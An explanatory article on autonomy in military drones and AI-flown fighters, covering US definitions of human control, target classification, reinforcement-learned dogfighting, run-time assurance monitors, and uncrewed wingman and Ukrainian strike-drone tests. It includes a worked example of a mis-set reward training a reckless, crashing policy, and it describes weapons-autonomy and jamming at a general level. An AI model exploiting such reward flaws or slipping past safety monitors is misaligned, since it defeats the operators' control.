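# Autonomy in Military Drones and Robotic Soldiers: How Humans and AI Share Decisions

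## Which decisions a weapon system takes and what human control means

Autonomy in a weapon system is its capacity to carry out parts of an attack without a person directing them. Armed forces have fielded guns, missiles and drones with some of that capacity for decades. Artificial intelligence (AI) software has since widened it. The software can pick out a vehicle in a camera image, keep a drone on its target after the radio link fails, fly a fighter aircraft in an air combat test, and sort intelligence into lists of proposed targets. In each case, people keep some decisions and hand over others. Whether a machine is autonomous therefore depends on which decision is meant, and public debate tends not to specify this.

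The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, notes that governments have not agreed on a definition of an autonomous weapon. Much of the debate uses terms from the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The White House has since ordered the department to review and update the directive within 90 days. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) argues for tightening the directive's terms and keeping its basic scheme.

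### One attack, step by step

Suppose a brigade learns that an enemy supply truck is moving along a road twenty kilometres behind the front, and sends a drone with a camera and a warhead to destroy it. A person or software has to fly the drone to the road, search, establish that a vehicle is the enemy truck and not a farmer's lorry, choose to attack it, steer the drone into it, and check the damage. This sequence is called the targeting cycle, or "kill chain". Saying that software "decides" at one of these steps means only that its output determines what happens next and no person has to confirm it.

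| Step | Remotely piloted | Semi-autonomous | Operator-supervised autonomous | Autonomous, unsupervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly and search | Operator steers and watches the video | Software may do both | Software | Software |
| Identify the vehicle | Operator | Software may suggest a label; operator judges | Software; operator can watch | Software |
| Select it for attack | Operator | Operator | Software | Software, within limits that people set before launch |
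| Strike | Operator steers to impact | Software may time the attack and home in | Software | Software |
| Call off the strike | Operator, while the link holds | Operator, if design and link allow | Operator, by design | Nobody |
| Assess the result | People, from video | People, perhaps with software | People, perhaps with software | Software, or people later |

The operator of a remotely piloted drone makes every decision until impact, so the drone depends on its radio link. Jamming, or deliberate radio interference, can end the attack at any point.

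A semi-autonomous drone can fly and search for targets by itself, but a person must choose which one it attacks. It may follow a road for half an hour, draw a box around each vehicle on the operator's screen and put the likeliest truck at the top of a list before waiting for the operator to choose. The operator can also choose before launch, by marking the truck in a picture from another drone. The drone then finds the truck and dives at it with nobody watching or touching the controls. It still counts as semi-autonomous, because a person picked that particular truck.

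Under operator supervision, the software selects a target, such as a truck, and begins an attack that continues unless the operator stops it. If the operator looks away, the truck is destroyed, whereas a semi-autonomous drone would not attack until its operator had chosen the target.

With an unsupervised drone, people make all their decisions before the launch. Officers choose the stretch of road, the hours, the kinds of vehicle that the software may attack and the point at which it must stop. They can set strict limits, such as ten minutes over a road that only the enemy army uses, but nobody looks at the truck before the drone hits it. Damage assessment gets the least attention of all the steps, though an error there can affect the next attack. If the software classifies a burning truck as intact, the brigade may send a second drone to a place where rescuers have gathered.

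### The American definitions and the loop

The Department of Defense calls a weapon system autonomous if, after someone activates it, it "can select and engage targets" with no more input from an operator. This category includes operator-supervised weapons, which are "designed to provide operators with the ability to intervene and terminate engagements", including after a weapon failure, "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A semi-autonomous weapon system, once activated, "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The two categories therefore differ in whether the system or an operator selects the target. The department defines selection as "the identification of an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement". Under this definition, a system that recognises an object as a truck has not selected it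 until it identifies that particular truck for attack.

The 2012 version of the directive used the term "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that the revision dropped "human" but defines an operator as a person, so the meaning seems unchanged.

A "specific target group" is a discrete set of targets, such as a particular formation of tanks. In the example, the brigade could select a convoy of four trucks it has seen and let the drones divide the trucks among themselves, but the weapon would not count as semi-autonomous if the brigade selected "any truck of this model on this road." The department's glossary expressly excludes both general classes and specific types of target, although Just Security treats the exclusion of such broad classes as only suggested by the wording.

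The glossary leaves open how long a group of targets counts as a group. In an example from Just Security, a reconnaissance aircraft spots a tank formation, and twenty minutes later a brigade launches a drone swarm at it. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. The commander approved an attack on those tanks, but to find them again the drones must distinguish them from any others nearby, which looks much like target selection by software.

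The classification of homing missiles has a similar weakness, because it depends partly on how soldiers use them. Some homing missiles lock on to a target only after launch, when the seeker in the nose switches on and picks up whatever lies in its field of view. The Department of Defense classes these as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that maximize the likelihood that the seeker will find only the target they chose. If a crew fired the same missile into an area where it had not picked out any target, the missile would be hard to tell from an autonomous weapon.

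Many writers prefer to describe human control in terms of a decision "loop". With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack; with a human on the loop, a person watches and can stop it; with a human out of the loop, no person can intervene after activation. The Congressional Research Service matches these phrases to semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and autonomous weapons, respectively. The match is rough, since a person "in the loop" may have finished deciding before launch, and sources differ on it. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on lethal autonomous weapons, equates "on the loop" with semi-autonomous and classes a sentry gun as out of the loop even though its commander can switch it off. Under the US definitions, a gun with a usable off switch would more likely be an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. A claim that a weapon "keeps a human in the loop" therefore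 needs checking against the speaker's definition of the term.

US policy requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human in the loop. The Congressional Research Service reads this as human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to employ a weapon, a broader and looser standard than manual control. An officer who sets the road, the hours and the vehicle types for the unsupervised drone might satisfy it. American diplomats said in 2016 that they had left the standard vague on purpose because the right level of judgment depends on the circumstances. "Meaningful human control", the phrase many advocates of new treaty rules prefer, has no settled definition either.

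### Autonomy belongs to functions

The table above shows why "an autonomous drone" is an ambiguous phrase: the same drone can fall in different columns at different steps. One drone's software may take off, navigate without satellite signals, avoid obstacles and search a valley, but need human approval to strike. Another drone may need a pilot until the last seconds of the flight, when its software takes over. The first drone is more autonomous in flight but less autonomous in the strike.

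In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) list the jobs that software could take over in a combat aircraft: navigation, fuel use, target identification, target selection, engagement, the timing of weapons release, damage assessment and analysis after the mission. Each can go wrong in its own way. For example, a navigation error can take the aircraft to the wrong place, while an identification error can kill the wrong people. They argue that an objection to one of these systems often doesn't hold for another, so critics and defenders of "military AI" end up arguing about different systems.

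The American rules partly follow the same logic. The Department of Defense's directive lets software in a semi-autonomous weapon acquire, track and identify potential targets, point them out to operators, rank those an operator has selected, time the shot and home in on the target, as long as an operator chooses the targets. The directive does not cover unarmed aircraft, however independently they fly. In a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the US government accepted that the appropriate level of human judgment can differ "even across different functions in a weapon system".

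### Capability, permission and the chance to stop

Even for a single function, people confuse what the software can do, what its users permit it to do, and what a person could still prevent after the attack begins.

Just Security reports that the Altius 600 and 700, drones from the American company Anduril, can recognise and track targets, coordinate attacks as a group and run an entire mission without help. Anduril has marketed them with an operator "on the loop", who supervises and can step in. But in a 2023 interview the company's chief executive described a stricter practice, in which the operator makes the final call to engage or abort. By that account, the Altius can work as an autonomous weapon, but its users run it as a semi-autonomous one. The evidence for both claims comes largely from Anduril, which has reasons to advertise capability to buyers and restraint to everyone else. The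 interview also does not show what soldiers do with the drone at the front, or how easily a change of settings would remove the approval step.

Outsiders find it much harder to establish what a weapon is permitted to do than what it is able to do, because the permission may exist only in an order or a menu setting. For example, a 2021 UN report said the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, may have been used in Libya's civil war without a data link to an operator, and some analysts concluded that it had acted fully autonomously. Its maker, STM, disputes this and says a human operator performs its strikes. The drone's technical specification is not enough to determine who is right about a particular attack.

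Whether an operator can stop an attack depends on the time left and the radio link. If the drone in the example dives at 40 metres a second and the operator first notices a red cross on the truck's roof at 200 metres, five seconds remain. The video may arrive half a second late, the operator needs a second or two to understand it and another to press the abort key, and the drone needs room to pull up. The operator might just manage to stop the attack. If the cross becomes visible only at 80 metres, two seconds remain, which is too little time to abort. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition (a drone that circles until it attacks), left most of the flying to the operator but took over for the final dive, when the least time remains to abort.

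If jamming cuts the link, the drone receives no commands. It then breaks off, circles and waits, or carries on, depending on what its engineers chose earlier. A supervised autonomous drone that carries on is unsupervised for the rest of that attack. This is why it matters that the US definition of supervision excludes an operator who can intervene only after the damage is done. The Department of Defense also requires weapons to keep to the time and area that the commander intended, and to break off or ask for further operator input when they cannot. These limits still work without a link, but they guard against a drone that strays and do little to prevent an attack on a wrong target inside the permitted area.

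### Automatic firing before modern AI

Weapons made some targeting decisions before they used machine learning. In missiles that home on radar transmissions, such as the American Shrike, the sensors determined what the missile finally hit. Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition from the early 1990s, went further. It finds, selects and destroys radar transmitters within an area chosen by the people who launch it, and Just Security describes it as arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. Other examples, from Wood and colleagues, are the Brimstone anti-tank missile and the LRASM, an American anti-ship missile that can pick out specific ships within a group. Both make the final selection within limits that designers and operators set beforehand.

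Militaries let defensive weapons fire automatically because people can be too slow to respond. An anti-ship missile flying just below the speed of sound covers a kilometre in about three seconds, too little time for a sailor to see it, judge it and aim. The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-directed gun that protects ships, can detect and shoot by itself. Israel's Iron Dome, a missile system against incoming rockets, detects objects by radar and uses data such as their direction and speed to determine which are worth intercepting. People can supervise both systems, but *Warfare* says their ability to monitor and react "pales in comparison to the machine". The American Patriot air-defence system also has an automatic mode, and Patriot units shot down friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003. With such weapons, the most useful decision people can make is usually whether to switch on the automatic mode, given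 what else is flying nearby.

US policy exempts some operator-supervised weapons from the extra senior approval that other autonomous weapons need. To qualify, a weapon must protect crewed ships or bases against sudden or massed attack and select only objects, not people, as targets.

Samsung Techwin and Korea University developed the SGR-A1, a sentry gun, to take over guard duty along South Korea's border with North Korea. The system received government funding from 2003 and reached the prototype stage in 2006. It has a thermal camera, a laser rangefinder, a microphone and a mount for a machine gun or grenade launcher. According to published descriptions, it treats anyone who enters the demilitarised zone as an enemy and asks for a spoken access code. If the person doesn't give a valid code, the possible responses are an alarm, rubber bullets or live fire. An operator can override the system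 and speak through it.

Sources disagree on whether the gun can fire without an operator's order. A 2008 study at California Polytechnic State University reported that a soldier could fire it manually or the robot could fire in a fully automatic mode, and several news organisations repeated this. In 2010 a Samsung Techwin spokesman, Huh Kwang-hak, denied it, saying the robots could watch automatically but could not automatically fire on what they detected. Both statements could be true if the company had removed or locked the automatic mode in the guns it delivered, but that is a guess. South Korea has kept the project so secret that even the number of guns reportedly deployed on the border is unknown, and the public evidence does not settle whether they can fire automatically.

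### How software recognises a target

These older weapons work without modern AI because each detects something easy to sense: a radar signal, a fast object on a collision course, or a warm body in an area where nobody is allowed. The sentry gun does not have to tell soldiers from farmers if its designers assume that no farmers will be there. The truck on the road is harder to identify because it may be partly hidden by a tree and looks like many civilian trucks.

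Engineers usually use machine learning to make a program recognize an object such as a truck, rather than writing a rule for what a truck looks like. They collect many correctly labeled pictures, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the program, often millions of them, until its outputs mostly match the labels. Computer vision is the use of such methods on images. A classifier is a program that assigns each image, or part of one, to one of several categories.

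The quality of such software depends heavily on the pictures used to train it. The South Korean firm Hanwha Aerospace makes an anti-tank missile, the Cheongeom, whose software learned from more than 800,000 frames and can capture fixed targets without an operator in an emergency. Wood and colleagues calculate that this amounts to about nine hours of film at cinema speed, or under four hours at 60 frames a second, and doubt that it is enough for a weapon that kills. Their doubt is fair, but running time is a weak measure, because 800,000 well-chosen stills could cover far more than nine hours of continuous film. A better measure would be how often the software errs on vehicles, weather and camouflage that were absent from its training, which cannot be worked out from the number of frames.

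A classifier normally attaches a confidence score to its label. Say it knows three categories and gives the object on the road raw scores of 4 for "military truck", 2 for "tank" and 1 for "car". A common method raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to each score and divides by the total:

confidence in "military truck" = e⁴ / (e⁴ + e² + e¹) ≈ 54.6 / 64.7 ≈ 0.84

The screen shows 84 per cent for military truck. It is safe to read this as an 84 per cent chance that the object is a military truck only if engineers have checked the scores against known cases and found that labels with this score are right about 84 times in 100. Even then, the check holds only for conditions like those of the test. The scores for truck, tank and car must also add up to 100 per cent. If the object is an ambulance, which is not on the list, the system still divides the full 100 per cent among those three labels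 and may give truck a high score.

When targets are rare, a larger share of the classifier's alarms are false. Suppose a thousand vehicles use the road in a day and ten are enemy trucks. The classifier catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other 990, or about twenty vehicles. It labels about 98 per cent of all the vehicles correctly, but only nine of its roughly 29 alarms are correct, fewer than one in three.

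Designers therefore set a threshold score, below which the software does not flag a vehicle or may not attack it. Raising the threshold spares more lorries but lets more enemy trucks through. In a semi-autonomous drone, the threshold determines which vehicles the software flags for the operator. In an unsupervised drone, it replaces the operator's final check, and the person who set it may have done so months earlier without a specific location in mind.

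## How AI flies fighter aircraft and uncrewed wingmen

Flying a fighter aircraft takes far more skill than diving a drone onto a truck, because the fighter has to manoeuvre for minutes against an opponent who is trying to shoot it down. The software that could replace its pilot works in three layers. Flight control keeps the aircraft flying and turns commands such as "roll left and climb" into control-surface movements and engine settings. Mission autonomy chooses those commands and decides where to fly, how to hold formation and where to point the sensors. Weapon release covers the decision to fire and the steps that carry it out.

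Computers have had most of the authority over flight control for decades. The F-16, an American fighter from the 1970s, is aerodynamically unstable, so a computer adjusts its control surfaces many times a second, and the pilot only sends it requests through the stick. Engineers write this software as equations they can check. Pilots made almost all mission decisions until machine learning began to take on some of them around 2020. Headlines that AI "flew a fighter" usually refer only to this mission autonomy. Under stated Air Force policy, people still control weapon release in the US programme for uncrewed fighters. Tom's Hardware's *F-22 Raptor pilot successfully demonstrates command of 'wingman' fighter drone* similarly separates tactical autonomy, safe flight control and weapons authorization, and notes that each needs its own tests.

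### How a program learns air combat

Engineers trained the AI pilots in the best-known tests with reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and gradually changes to collect more reward. A program can learn to recognise trucks from correctly labelled pictures, but nobody can label the correct move at one moment in a dogfight, because whether a hard left turn was right depends on what both aircraft do over the next half minute. Engineers therefore score the outcome, and the program learns through training which manoeuvres earn higher scores.

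Perhaps ten times a second, the program receives observations, such as its own speed, height and attitude and the opponent's distance, direction and heading. It outputs actions, meaning positions for the stick, rudder and throttle. A simulator works out where both aircraft will be a tenth of a second later and returns a reward. The designers might give points for a position behind the opponent and within gun range, more points for a hit, and a deduction for a crash. The rule that turns observations into actions is the policy, usually a neural network with a great many adjustable numbers. Training adjusts them to maximise the expected discounted reward:

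J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …]

Here π is the policy, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and E is the average over many fights with different starting positions and opponents. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.98 per second, a reward 10 seconds away counts for 82 per cent of its value, and a reward 30 seconds away counts for 55 per cent.

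At first the policy moves the controls more or less at random and usually flies the aircraft into the ground. Over a very large number of simulated fights, training makes the actions that preceded high rewards more likely. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes how one team organised this training for a contest run by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). The team trained several policies, each for one aspect of an engagement, and a selector that switches between them during the fight. It also used curriculum learning, in which easier tasks come before harder ones, and spread the training over many computers.

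Training relies entirely on the reward, so carelessly chosen point values produce reckless flying. Suppose a program gains 100 points for shooting down its opponent and loses 10 for hitting the ground. If it follows the opponent into a steep dive, it scores a kill in 60 per cent of fights and crashes in the other 40 per cent. If it stays high and waits, it scores a kill in half the fights and draws the rest, for no points. Diving earns an average of 56 points per fight and waiting earns 50, so training favours the dive.

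Dive: 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 10 = 56

Stay high: 0.5 × 100 = 50

Training will favour the dive, and the resulting pilot flies into the ground in two fights out of five. Without discounting, a crash penalty above 25 points would make staying high the better tactic. Discounting raises that threshold. If the dive ends the fight after ten seconds, staying high takes thirty, and γ is 0.98 per second, then the dive is worth about 46 points and staying high about 27. The penalty now has to exceed about 67 points, so a designer who chose 40 because it looked ample would still get a reckless pilot. With a penalty of many thousands, the policy that scores best may instead be one that never flies low, or that avoids the fight.

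Even after developers fix the reward, a policy can learn to depend on the simulator's errors, because no simulator matches the real aircraft exactly. For example, it might rely on a turn slightly tighter than the real wing can sustain. Developers can vary the simulated weight, drag and sensor delay from fight to fight so that the policy does not depend on any single value, but they still have to test it in a real aircraft. DARPA and the Air Force first flew learned policies in a real fighter in December 2022. The team had no major problems but found differences from the simulator's results (DARPA, 2023). The opponents and weapons on those flights were still simulated.

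### A simpler controller that can take over

Engineers cannot test a neural network on every situation it might meet, and they can rarely prove that it will always fly safely. Run-time assurance lets the network fly anyway by adding simpler software to keep the aircraft within safety limits. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a version called the Simplex architecture, in which a monitor detects when the aircraft is about to breach a limit and a switch passes control to a backup controller that engineers have verified. Another version corrects the network's commands gradually as the aircraft approaches the limit, instead of switching abruptly.

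The backup does not have to fight or even continue the mission. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats this smaller role as fundamental to the scheme, because a backup that does much less can be small enough to verify. The paper also argues that software that relies on learned perception should not have unconstrained authority over safety-critical behaviour.

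The best-known backup of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), overrides human pilots. US F-16s have carried it since 2014. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it takes the controls, rolls the wings level, pulls up and then returns control to the pilot. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* describes a general scheme in which the unverified controller can be either a human pilot or a neural network.

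Pilots tolerate this override because it acts late. An aircraft flying at 250 metres a second in a 30-degree dive loses 125 metres of height every second. If rolling level takes 1.5 seconds, the aircraft loses about 190 metres during the roll, then roughly another 210 in a pull-up at five times the force of gravity. With a 50-metre margin, the system has to act about 450 metres above the ground, 3.6 seconds before impact. If it acted at 1,000 metres, it would keep interrupting pilots who dive on purpose, and they would want it switched off. By 450 metres, a pilot who is conscious and knows where the ground is would normally have pulled up already, so the override rarely goes against what the pilot wants. Pilots still have to watch the terrain. Colonel James Valpiani, then commandant of the US Air Force Test Pilot School, described the system as only a backup in Defense News' *US Air Force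 stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024).

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) lists the additional rules needed to apply the idea to a neural network that flies a wingman aircraft. The assurance software must correct any command that would bring the aircraft too close to another or take it out of its approved airspace. Its manoeuvres must not overstress the airframe or, on test flights with people aboard, the pilot's body. It should intervene only when necessary. If an error prevents it from correcting a command, it must inform the human pilot, and control passes to that pilot automatically. An uncrewed aircraft has nobody aboard to take control, so its designers need another fallback, such as a fixed route home.

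Proving in advance that the backup is always safe becomes very hard in formations, because one aircraft's escape manoeuvre may cross another's path. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replaced that proof with checks during flight. The aircraft keeps a plan that the software has already checked is safe, and switches to it if the next command would leave the aircraft without a safe escape manoeuvre. They proved that the scheme prevents collisions and tested it on simulated groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks. The networks sometimes produced unsafe commands, but the aircraft did not collide.

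All these safeguards enforce limits that engineers can express as geometry or force, such as height above the ground, distance to the next aircraft and load on the wing. A guard against shooting at the wrong aircraft is much harder to build, because the monitor would have to identify the target more reliably than the software it supervises. A wingman could fly safely beside other aircraft and still fire at an airliner that its sensors had mislabelled.

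### From simulated dogfights to a real F-16

DARPA began with a deliberately narrow problem in its AlphaDogfight Trials of 2020, a one-on-one fight within visual range between two simulated F-16s. It chose the dogfight because human pilots must master its basic manoeuvres before they move on to missions such as escort or attacks on air defences. The eight finalists' programs ranged from hand-written rules to systems that learned the whole task. The winner, from the small American company Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five of their simulated fights.

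The conditions favoured the programs. The simulator gave them the opponent's exact position and motion, which no real sensor does. The human felt none of the physical sensations of flight, and crashing had no consequences for either side. The result was good evidence that reinforcement learning could produce fast, precise manoeuvres given perfect information, but it did not show whether a program could find or recognise an opponent.

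DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme then moved to the X-62A, a modified F-16 that the Test Pilot School uses for experiments. The aircraft made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, according to DefenseScoop (2024), and progressed to close fights, including nose-to-nose passes, against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could disengage the AI independently, but the U.S. Air Force says they never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights.

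Breaking Defense (2024) reported that officials called the results impressive but withheld the AI's win-loss record for national security reasons. The public therefore has evidence that a learned policy can fly a real fighter close to another aircraft without its safety pilots stepping in, but none on whether it fights better than a person. The program's managers put more weight on the first point, and one told Defense News that the program was not primarily about dogfighting. The Test Pilot School also studied how far pilots trusted the AI to handle the close fight. That trust matters for crewed aircraft too, because a pilot who keeps checking the software gains little from handing over the controls.

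### Longer ranges and real sensors

Fighters now carry missiles that can hit an aircraft before either pilot can see the other. Fights beyond visual range depend less on tight turns than on timing, such as when to close in, when to shoot and when to turn away from the opponent's missile. In 2025 an AI agent called Centaur, from the German company Helsing, took control of a Swedish Gripen E fighter for fights of this kind. Saab (2025), the aircraft's manufacturer, announced three flights beginning on 28 May, and Sweden's defence procurement agency funded the work. On the third flight, on 3 June, Centaur flew against a crewed Gripen D, according to TWZ's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements*.

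Osborne reports in *Helsing And Saab-Developed Artificial Intelligence Flies Gripen* that the AI agent flying the Gripen was trained through reinforcement learning. The aircraft flew real manoeuvres in simulated combat, without real missiles. A safety pilot stood by throughout (Airframer, *Centaur AI guides Gripen E through autonomous Baltic combat*, 2025).

Accounts of the flights differ on weapon release. Saab wrote that Centaur "cued the pilot to fire", whereas Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing’s AI agent Centaur successfully tested on Saab Gripen E fighter* says the agent issued "fire commands". Both phrases may describe the same symbol on the pilot's display. The difference would matter greatly in a war, because a cue leaves the pilot to decide whether to fire and a command sent straight to a missile does not. The flights used no live missiles, so they could not fully test direct commands.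 Public information about the agent's performance comes mainly from the two companies behind it.

Another weakness of the earlier tests was that the X-62A's AI agents worked with simulated target data. In April 2026, an infrared sensor in a pod instead tracked a real T-38 trainer jet and sent its detections to the agent, which steered the X-62A into position to attack. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 such intercepts in eight flights. This is a manufacturer's count, not a success rate, and the agent had to follow only one known aircraft, without distinguishing between friendly, hostile and civilian ones. Still, live sensor data made this a harder test of mission autonomy than a dogfight with perfect information.

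A second series that month put an outside developer's agent into the X-62A and tested stronger safety rules. These rules are meant to keep the aircraft within operating limits set by its users, according to EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, which carries the Test Pilot School's account. This is run-time assurance again, but users can change the limits.

There is only one X-62A, which limits how much anyone can learn from it. In July 2026 DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent had flown an F-16 from the operational fleet. Engineers had fitted the jet with a kit from a programme called VENOM, automating its flight controls and sensors without altering its core software. Smith (2026) explains in *AI Agent Flies Modified F-16 in DARPA, Air Force VENOM Test* that a test pilot stays in the cockpit and can change between human and AI control with a switch.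 DARPA calls this "human-on-the-loop" and Smith calls it "human-in-the-loop", but in both cases the pilot is supervising the flying, not weapons.

The VENOM flights matter mainly because of how many aircraft they make available. DARPA plans to use the converted F-16s to test several AI agents in live scenarios, including fights beyond visual range, and to study how far people can trust the agents.

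### Who decides what on an American wingman

Unlike the aircraft in those tests, an uncrewed wingman has no pilot aboard, so a person has to direct it by radio or in advance. The US Air Force calls these jets collaborative combat aircraft and wants them to fly with crewed fighters, carry extra missiles and sensors, and take risks that would otherwise fall to pilots. In June 2026 it ordered two designs into production, Anduril's FQ-44A and General Atomics' FQ-42A. The prototypes are designated YFQ-44A and YFQ-42A.

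The Air Force buys the aircraft and their mission autonomy software separately. Under the contracts described in Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026), those two companies build the aircraft, while six firms compete to supply the software. Three of the six, Anduril, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI, started first, and the Air Force plans to name one main supplier by summer 2027, about a year after the aircraft went into production. A government-owned software standard lets the Air Force move programs from one aircraft to another, and by February 2026 it had run government-owned autonomy software on both prototypes. A software update could therefore change how the pilot and the machine divide the work without any visible change to the aircraft.

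In October 2026, an F-22 pilot tested the pilot's part of that division. According to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*, the pilot sent broad tactical instructions to one YFQ-44A, and its software turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. A year earlier, another F-22 pilot had used a cockpit tablet to control an older General Atomics drone, the MQ-20, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-22 Pilot Controls ‘CCA Surrogate’ Drone from Cockpit*. Broad instructions are almost necessary because a fighter pilot who is already flying, reading sensors and judging threats has no time to steer a second jet by hand. Each demonstration involved only one drone, so neither tested how many aircraft one person can direct.

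The order could be quite general. Tom's Hardware gives the example of telling the uncrewed aircraft to watch for enemy air defences and attack them while the pilot deals with enemy fighters. The software would then work out its route and altitude, where to point its sensors and when it was in range. Whether it could also fire depends on the rules for weapon release.

The first American test shot shows how those rules work in a simple case. In July 2026 a YFQ-44A took off from Edwards Air Force Base in California. Anduril's software received a target track, a continuously updated estimate of the target's position and movement. An operator ordered the aircraft to engage the target, and it fired a real AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile. *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* (Trevithick, 2026) quotes an Anduril executive describing this sequence. Because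 the target existed only as data, the wingman did not have to find an aircraft or tell a hostile one from a friendly one, and nobody could check whether the missile would have hit.

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* states that these aircraft "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator can decide to release one. In the same announcement, General Dale White says that the aircraft can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". These statements can both be true if a person picks the target and the software handles the approach, timing and launch. Under the Pentagon's definitions, an aircraft that works this way is a semi-autonomous weapon system.

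How much is left to the software then depends on the parameters. If they allowed an attack on any hostile aircraft in an area, rather than on one tracked aircraft, the software would select the target. The Air Force's ban on autonomous firing appears to rule this out, but the announcement does not define the parameters.

Another gap is what happens when a wingman loses its radio link. The Air Force says that the operator keeps command and control "at all times", but an enemy with jammers will try to prevent this. If a wingman may not fire without its link, the enemy can disarm it by jamming. If an earlier approval stays valid, the target may have mixed with other aircraft or left the area by the time the wingman fires. According to Tom's Hardware, the programme still has to test electronic interference and interrupted communications, among other things.

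In November 2026, General Atomics' YFQ-42A also fired an AIM-120, again at a digital target over the Mojave Desert, according to Stassis (2026) in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*. It launched the missile from an internal weapons bay, which makes the aircraft harder to detect by radar than if it carried missiles under its wings, as the YFQ-44A does. Both types were due to take part in the Emerald Flag exercise in December, according to Singsit (2026) in *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*.

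The Air Force's plans have grown faster than this test record. In June it spoke of more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade. Trevithick (2026) reports in *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* that by September it wanted at least 500 by 2032, as a step toward a long-term fleet of about 1,000. By early December 2026, each design had fired a missile, but only at a simulated target, and the programme had not yet chosen its main autonomy software.

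### Turkish, Chinese and European aircraft

Turkey and Australia had already fired at physical targets. In December 2025 a Turkish Kizilelma, a jet drone built much like a fighter, launched two Turkish-made Gökdoğan missiles, one of them at a target drone. Later that month an Australian MQ-28 Ghost Bat, which Boeing developed, hit a jet-powered target drone with an AIM-120. These tests tried out the aircraft and missile together more fully than the American ones, which had no physical target. Trevithick's article on the YFQ-44A shot recounts both tests but does not cover who approved each shot or what the software worked out for itself, so they reveal less about control.

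China is harder still to assess. It displayed several jet-powered uncrewed combat aircraft at a parade in Beijing in September 2025, and Tom's Hardware lists China and Sweden among the countries experimenting with one operator commanding several drones. But a parade display doesn't show how an aircraft's software behaves in flight or whether a person has to approve an attack, and China's armed forces have published little that clarifies either.

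In Europe, the most advanced public test of an AI pilot trained by machine learning is still Centaur's, in a crewed fighter. For uncrewed wingmen, some governments are turning to American designs. Indian Defense News' *Collaborative Combat Aircraft History* (2026) reports that the Netherlands agreed in April 2026 to acquire prototypes jointly with the U.S. Air Force, and that General Atomics plans to build variants of its aircraft in Germany. The American rule on weapon release does not automatically come with such an aircraft, so a European air force that buys one would have to write its own rule and decide whether to enforce it through software or only through pilots' orders.

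## How strike drones finish an attack without their operator

Drone operators in Ukraine regularly lose their radio link, often just before impact. The link carries video of the target to the operator and the commands that can still turn the drone away. When it fails, the attack fails too unless software completes it. In *Russia's War, Artificial Intelligence, and the Race to Delegate Killing*, Shekhovtsov attributes the rapid development of drones on both sides mainly to advances in jamming this signal. Depending on the design, the software may follow a vehicle the operator has marked, look for a type of vehicle in an area the operator has chosen, or work without a link from launch.

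### Why the link fails near the target

A jammer drowns out the operator's commands with radio noise. Soldiers can mount one on the vehicle they want to protect. The noise the drone receives grows as it approaches, because radio power in open air falls with the square of the distance. Suppose the operator is 10 kilometres from the target. As the drone flies from 2,000 metres to 500 metres from the jammer, the noise becomes 16 times stronger, while the operator's signal loses about 30 per cent of its strength.

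Hills and buildings can block the link between a drone and its operator even without jamming. A drone that dives at a truck in a valley may drop out of its operator's line of sight, so the video breaks up just before impact. A satellite link avoids this problem but can also fail. The Hornet, an American-designed strike drone that Ukraine uses in large numbers, connects to its operator through Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. UNIAN, a Ukrainian news agency retelling a Business Insider report, cites Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses combat lessons for a Ukrainian drone regiment. He says that steep dives and hard manoeuvres sometimes break the antenna's contact with the satellite. Russia also jams Starlink, although Euromaidan Press (2026) notes that one of its jammers, the Volna Kupol Garant, emits so much energy that it is easy to detect.

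Jamming also disrupts satellite navigation, but software can take over that task. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes a drone that finds its position by comparing images from a downward-facing camera with stored satellite images. Such a drone can cross a jammed area by itself, and a person can still choose the target.

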